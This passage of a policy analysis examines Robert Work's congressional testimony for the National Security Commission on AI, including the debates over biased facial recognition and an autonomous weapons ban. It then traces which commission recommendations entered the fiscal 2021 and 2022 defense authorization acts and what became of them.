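Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, raised a different problem with targeting in September 2020. He cited a federal study in which facial recognition falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, and said he was particularly concerned about AI that picks targets for the military or the police. He thought more diverse research teams would help, but less than 0.5 percent of the $4.1 billion the Pentagon spent on university research, or at most about $20 million, went to historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

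Work did not answer. Schmidt agreed with Brown and hoped that researchers could correct the algorithms. José-Marie Griffiths wanted developers to test for bias in many scenarios and to hire more widely. Mignon Clyburn described trying an AI product that "didn't see my face at all". Schmidt also accepted Brown's request that the commission look at a study of defense research at historically Black colleges. None of them said whether the Pentagon should keep a system with such known error rates away from targeting until someone fixed it.

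The omission bears on Work's argument at the 2021 hearing that AI could make targeting more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. A system that misidentifies some groups far more often than others could put those groups in more danger even if it made targeting more precise on average.

### The dispute over a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that if a weapon picks the wrong target, a court may find nobody to blame, because the commander did not choose that target and the programmer may not have foreseen it. They also hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person it can only process as data. Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* (2026) warns that armed forces are already using the technology and that each delay in making binding law puts civilians at risk. The campaign also shares Brown's worry about racial bias.

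The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in their final report. They argued that governments had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably violate a ban while the United States complied. They also trusted the Pentagon's existing reviews to keep American weapons lawful. The verification argument is the strongest, because a software update could let a drone attack without human permission and leave its appearance unchanged. The lack of a definition is a weaker argument, because negotiators could write one.

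According to Reuters, Work also told a commission meeting in January 2021 that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and that there was a "moral imperative" to at least pursue this hypothesis. He cited no trial of the hypothesis to Congress in March.

In 2020, Langevin asked about international efforts, including at the United Nations. Work named the expert group on autonomous weapons that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. He called it the "primary place" for the debate and said that the Pentagon and State Department were well represented there. He did not mention that the United States opposed a new treaty there.

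Work was more enthusiastic about an online meeting that same week, where 100 officials from 13 democracies discussed how their militaries could use AI ethically. The JAIC hosted it and called the group the AI Partnership for Defense. Work thought it "a very positive first step" and was certain the commission would endorse it, though the commissioners had not yet discussed it. But Langevin had wanted to know how to influence countries that might ignore such limits, and none of those countries attended.

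Before the United Nations talks reached a decision in November 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Over the final two days, the majority gave up the protocol, then any reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and finally the word "negotiate". At about 3:30 on the final morning, the text became a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling the instrument's legal force.

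Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both countries, though he says the last objections came from Russia. That seems to support the commissioners' prediction that Russia would not accept real limits. It is a poor test of their wider case against a ban, however, because the United States was also working to weaken the text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028. Either government can still veto any agreement they produce.

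## Which recommendations entered the 2021 and 2022 defense acts, and what became of them

Congress put many of the commission's ideas into the defense acts for fiscal 2021 and 2022, though often in a weaker form than Work wanted. Many sections only require a study, a plan or a briefing. Congress left out most of the proposals that would have created new institutions or committed large sums.

It is harder to say which sections came from the commission. The clearest evidence is from July 2020, when the House Armed Services Committee (2020) listed amendments to its fiscal 2021 bill and described one package from Langevin and another from Stefanik as commission recommendations. The two sponsors also publicly credited the commission for other provisions. Some sections only resemble its advice, and other people wanted them too. In its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization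 Act 2021* (2021), for example, Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, credits itself with a leading role in shaping the section on the National AI Research Resource.

| Recommendation | Act and section | Link to the commission | Requires or permits | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC reports to the deputy secretary | 2021, section 232 | Langevin credited it | Requires, for two years | A larger office absorbed the JAIC in 2022 and moved under research and engineering in 2025 |
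| Board for the JAIC | 2021, section 233 | Langevin credited the House version | Requires, but only as an advisory board | The JAIC closed as a separate office in 2022 |
| Steering committee on emerging technology | 2021, section 236; 2022, section 216 | House label | Permits | Authority due to expire on 1 October 2025 |
| Check that the Pentagon can buy ethically developed AI | 2021, section 235 | House label | Requires an assessment and a briefing | Assessment due in mid-2021 |
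| Better use of direct hiring for AI staff | 2021, section 1751 | Resembles its advice | Requires new guidance | Guidance due in mid-2021 |
| National AI Research Resource | 2021, section 5106 | Resembles its advice | Requires a study and a plan | Pilot opened in January 2024 |
| AI readiness goals | 2022, section 226 | Sponsors credited the House version | Requires | Goals due in June 2022 |
| Improve the Joint Common Foundation | 2022, section 227 | Resembles its advice | Requires easier contracting | The JAIC, which ran it, closed in 2022 |
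| Shared data for AI developers | 2022, section 232 | Resembles its advice | Permits a pilot, after a report | Report due in September 2022 |
| Pentagon response to each recommendation | 2022, section 247 | Names the commission | Requires | Reporting period ended in December 2023 |
| Budgeting reform | 2022, section 1004 | Resembles its advice | Requires a new commission | That commission reported in March 2024 |

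Where the last column gives only a deadline, little public information is available about the outcome. Congress wanted most of these reports and briefings for its own committees and did not order the Pentagon to publish them.

### The JAIC's move and its successor

The House had drafted the JAIC's move within weeks of the commission's first quarterly memo. The text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, stamped 29 April 2020, required the center's director to report to the deputy secretary, with no time limit, but let the deputy delegate administrative duties to the chief information officer. According to Breaking Defense (2020), Langevin said at the subcommittee's session on the bill that June that the change was in line with the commission's recommendations.

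The final act was more cautious, guaranteeing the director a direct line to the deputy secretary for only two years. After that, the arrangement would continue only if the deputy secretary decided to keep it and told Congress (ETO AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021). The House had proposed a board of directors that would have mixed senior Pentagon officials with outsiders. Negotiators changed it into a board of advisers drawn entirely from universities and companies. Although such a board can give independent advice, it cannot make a service cooperate with the JAIC.

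Section 232 partly addressed the data problem that Stefanik had raised with Work. It required the secretary to issue rules within 180 days so that the JAIC's director could find, use and share the services' data and models. Work had asked that the JAIC be given the power to declassify data, but the section did not grant it.

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In 2022 it absorbed the JAIC, the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The new office also reported to the deputy secretary, as Work had wanted the JAIC to do. In August 2025 the Pentagon put the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. This again placed an official between the AI office and the deputy secretary, the arrangement Work had argued against in 2020, though the move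 could be defended as a way to bring research and applications together.

### How the steering committee changed in Congress

Langevin's amendment of July 2020 would have created the steering committee outright, with no end date. The commission had proposed three leaders for the committee, including the principal deputy director of national intelligence, but the amendment replaced that official with the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Work and his fellow witnesses objected to the substitution in September.

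The final act moved further from the commission's plan. Section 236 allowed the secretary of defense to establish the committee but did not require him to. It listed seven Pentagon officials as members, named no chair, and was to expire on 1 October 2024.

The negotiators improved on the House text in one respect by letting the committee recommend changes to existing programs and to the guidance the services follow in planning their budgets. But Work had wanted a committee that could redirect programs and find the money itself.

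Work repeated the request in March 2021, and Congress revised the committee that December. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* replaced most of the listed members with the three leaders the commission had recommended and made them joint chairs. It also extended the committee's work to the intelligence agencies, including their budget guidance, and moved the expiry date to 1 October 2025.

The commission got almost exactly the membership it had asked for. But the law still used the word "may," so it allowed the committee without requiring it. The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence now also had to act jointly, so either could prevent the committee from existing. The law therefore did not protect the committee from a change of leadership, which was the commission's reason for wanting it written into law.

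The Pentagon did not need either section to set up a group of this kind. Hicks ran a Deputy's Innovation Steering Group with the vice chairman, and they used it to oversee Replicator, a program announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The group had two of the three leaders Work had wanted. Because the Pentagon had created it internally, a later deputy secretary could drop it, as had happened to Work's panel.

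Congress eventually ordered the secretary, in the fiscal 2026 act, to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman. Its scope is much narrower than emerging technology as a whole. Members are to consider AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.

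### Hiring and training

On staffing, Langevin's package would have:

- trained the people who hire the Pentagon's software and AI specialists, starting with a fifth of them and eventually reaching 80 percent;
- given employees who were waiting for a security clearance somewhere unclassified to work;
- tried judging technical applicants partly by a portfolio of their work;
- rewarded people who took approved AI courses in their own time, with a 24-hour pass for service members or up to eight hours' leave for civilians.

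Stefanik's package would have opened at least ten part-time or fixed-term research posts for professors, half of them in AI and machine learning. The final act kept versions of several of these ideas, some as pilot programs. Stanford HAI also lists section 1751, which gave the secretary 180 days to review how the department used its direct-hiring power for AI and software staff, and to issue new guidance.

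These changes are useful and inexpensive, but they mostly help the Pentagon hire and train people who are already available. All of them are much smaller than the reserve corps or the academy.

One provision bears directly on Work's claim that the quickest gains would come from people already in uniform. In July 2020 Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, offered an amendment requiring the Pentagon to test coding and AI skills much as it tests foreign languages, keep the results in its personnel records, and pay people who did well. The committee's list did not attribute the amendment to the commission. A version became law in January 2021. When Work told Stefanik two months later that the department needed to label its coders, Congress had already ordered something very similar, but the Pentagon still had to carry it out.

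Langevin counted 13 commission provisions in the final act. He may well have included, for example, the JAIC's move, which was in the subcommittee's draft before he and Stefanik offered their packages. His count therefore does not show that the negotiators accepted all 11 House amendments and added two more.

### Computing for researchers, and chips

Section 5106 of the fiscal 2021 act set up a task force to study whether a National AI Research Resource was feasible and to write a plan for running it. The task force finished in January 2023, and a year later the National Science Foundation opened a pilot that gave researchers access to computing power and data from government agencies and companies. The pilot is closer to what the commission wanted than most of the results in the table, but its link to the commission is weak. Section 5106 was part of a large civilian AI program that Kendra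 Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, proposed in the House, and the committee did not label her amendment as coming from the commission.

On microelectronics, Stefanik's package would have required the president to appoint a panel to write a national strategy. The panel would have considered export controls, coordinated with allies, on two kinds of photolithography machine, the equipment Work later singled out in his written answer to Moulton. The final act went much further on money, authorizing federal subsidies for chip factories because other legislators had been pushing for them. Congress did not fund the subsidies until nineteen months later, when the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing.

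### The fiscal 2022 act

In 2021 the committee adopted another 11 amendments from Langevin and Stefanik by voice vote, according to Langevin's announcement, which Vote Smart has archived. He described all 11 as commission recommendations.

The House and Senate passed a compromise text that year without the usual formal conference, according to NGAUS's *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a summary by the National Guard's association. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) records that Biden signed the act on 27 December.

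Several House amendments have counterparts in the final act. One changed the national defense science and technology strategy so that the Pentagon would write it every four years, with near-term and long-term goals. Congress kept that strategy, and the Pentagon published one in 2023. Another created a chief digital recruiting officer, and the final act required the secretary to designate one. A third set readiness goals, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*, and section 226 of the final act did much the same.

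Section 226 was the closest Congress came to Work's goal of making the armed forces AI-ready by 2025. The law, as given in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226*, required the secretary of defense to look for uses of AI across the department and to set objectives and metrics within 180 days. The deadline fell in late June 2022, about nine months after the date Work had proposed. The objectives had to cover missing skills, spending, wargames, logistics and office functions such as budgeting.

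The section did not mention 2025 or define readiness. The Pentagon would choose its own goals and report on them, so it could comply with the law by setting modest ones. Congress would still have written goals to hold it to.

Two other sections covered the shared platform and its data, and both were narrower than Work's plan. As Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) describes them, section 227 told the secretary to change the Joint Common Foundation so that Pentagon offices could buy from leading AI companies more easily. Section 232 allowed for collections of training data that companies could also use, but only if the data was unclassified, so it did not settle who should be able to declassify data. A further section, 1531, ordered a working group of at least ten Pentagon offices to plan the computing infrastructure needed to build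 and test AI. This is probably the closest match to the common platform Work described, though it produced only a plan.

The act also addressed Griffiths's point about educating senior leaders. Section 228 required every general, admiral and senior civilian executive to take courses on emerging technology within five years.

Congress responded to complaints like Work's about the Pentagon's budgeting process by creating another commission, as the Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) notes. That commission recommended in March 2024 that the Pentagon replace the process. Such complaints are much older than the AI commission, so the creation of the budgeting commission is a poor measure of Work's influence.

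Section 247 is the only one in the table that names the commission. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* shows that the secretary had to report every year for two years on each recommendation addressed to the Pentagon. He had to give a timeline and the resources needed for each one he accepted, and justify each one he rejected. He also had to brief the committees on how much the department was spending on the accepted recommendations. This suited Slotkin's worry that the Pentagon would agree with the commission and then do nothing, because officials had to respond to every recommendation, though they did not have to accept any.

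### What Congress left out

Neither act created the Digital Service Academy or the National Reserve Digital Corps. In 2021, Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to create the corps, but it did not become law that year. The academy was harder to establish because it needed a campus, a staff and several years of funding before it could graduate anyone.

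Congress amended the law governing the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to make the under secretary for research and engineering its chief technical adviser rather than its co-chair. The adviser judges whether proposed requirements are technically feasible. This gave Work a fair part of what he wanted, though it left the military in charge of the council. In August 2025 the Pentagon stopped the council from approving the services' own requirements, so a co-chair would have had less to decide.

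The target of $8 billion a year for defense AI research did not become law either. Work wanted funding to reach that level by fiscal 2025. The Pentagon's AI request for that year was $1.8 billion, less than a quarter of the target, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

### What the testimony can have changed

Work first testified on 17 September 2020. By then the JAIC's move had been in the House's draft for more than four months, and the committee had received the two packages of amendments by 1 July, so his testimony cannot have put any of this into the bill. The drafting files for both packages had the commission's initials in their names. The quarterly memos, the commission's draft legislation, and two sponsors who had helped create the commission and did not need persuading are a much better explanation.

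He could still hope to influence the negotiations with the Senate, where the results were mixed. Houlahan had asked him for arguments in favor of the JAIC's move, and the negotiators kept it with a two-year limit. His answers may have helped, but negotiators often settle disagreements by putting an end date on a provision, and they could have done so without hearing from him. The joint statement had also called for adding the intelligence agencies to the steering committee, but the negotiators did not add them.

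The March 2021 hearing came at a better time, before the House committee had adopted its amendments for fiscal 2022. Section 216 then changed the steering committee as the witnesses wanted. But Work was asking for the same things as the commission's final report, which was less than two weeks old, so nobody can separate the effect of his testimony from the effect of the report.
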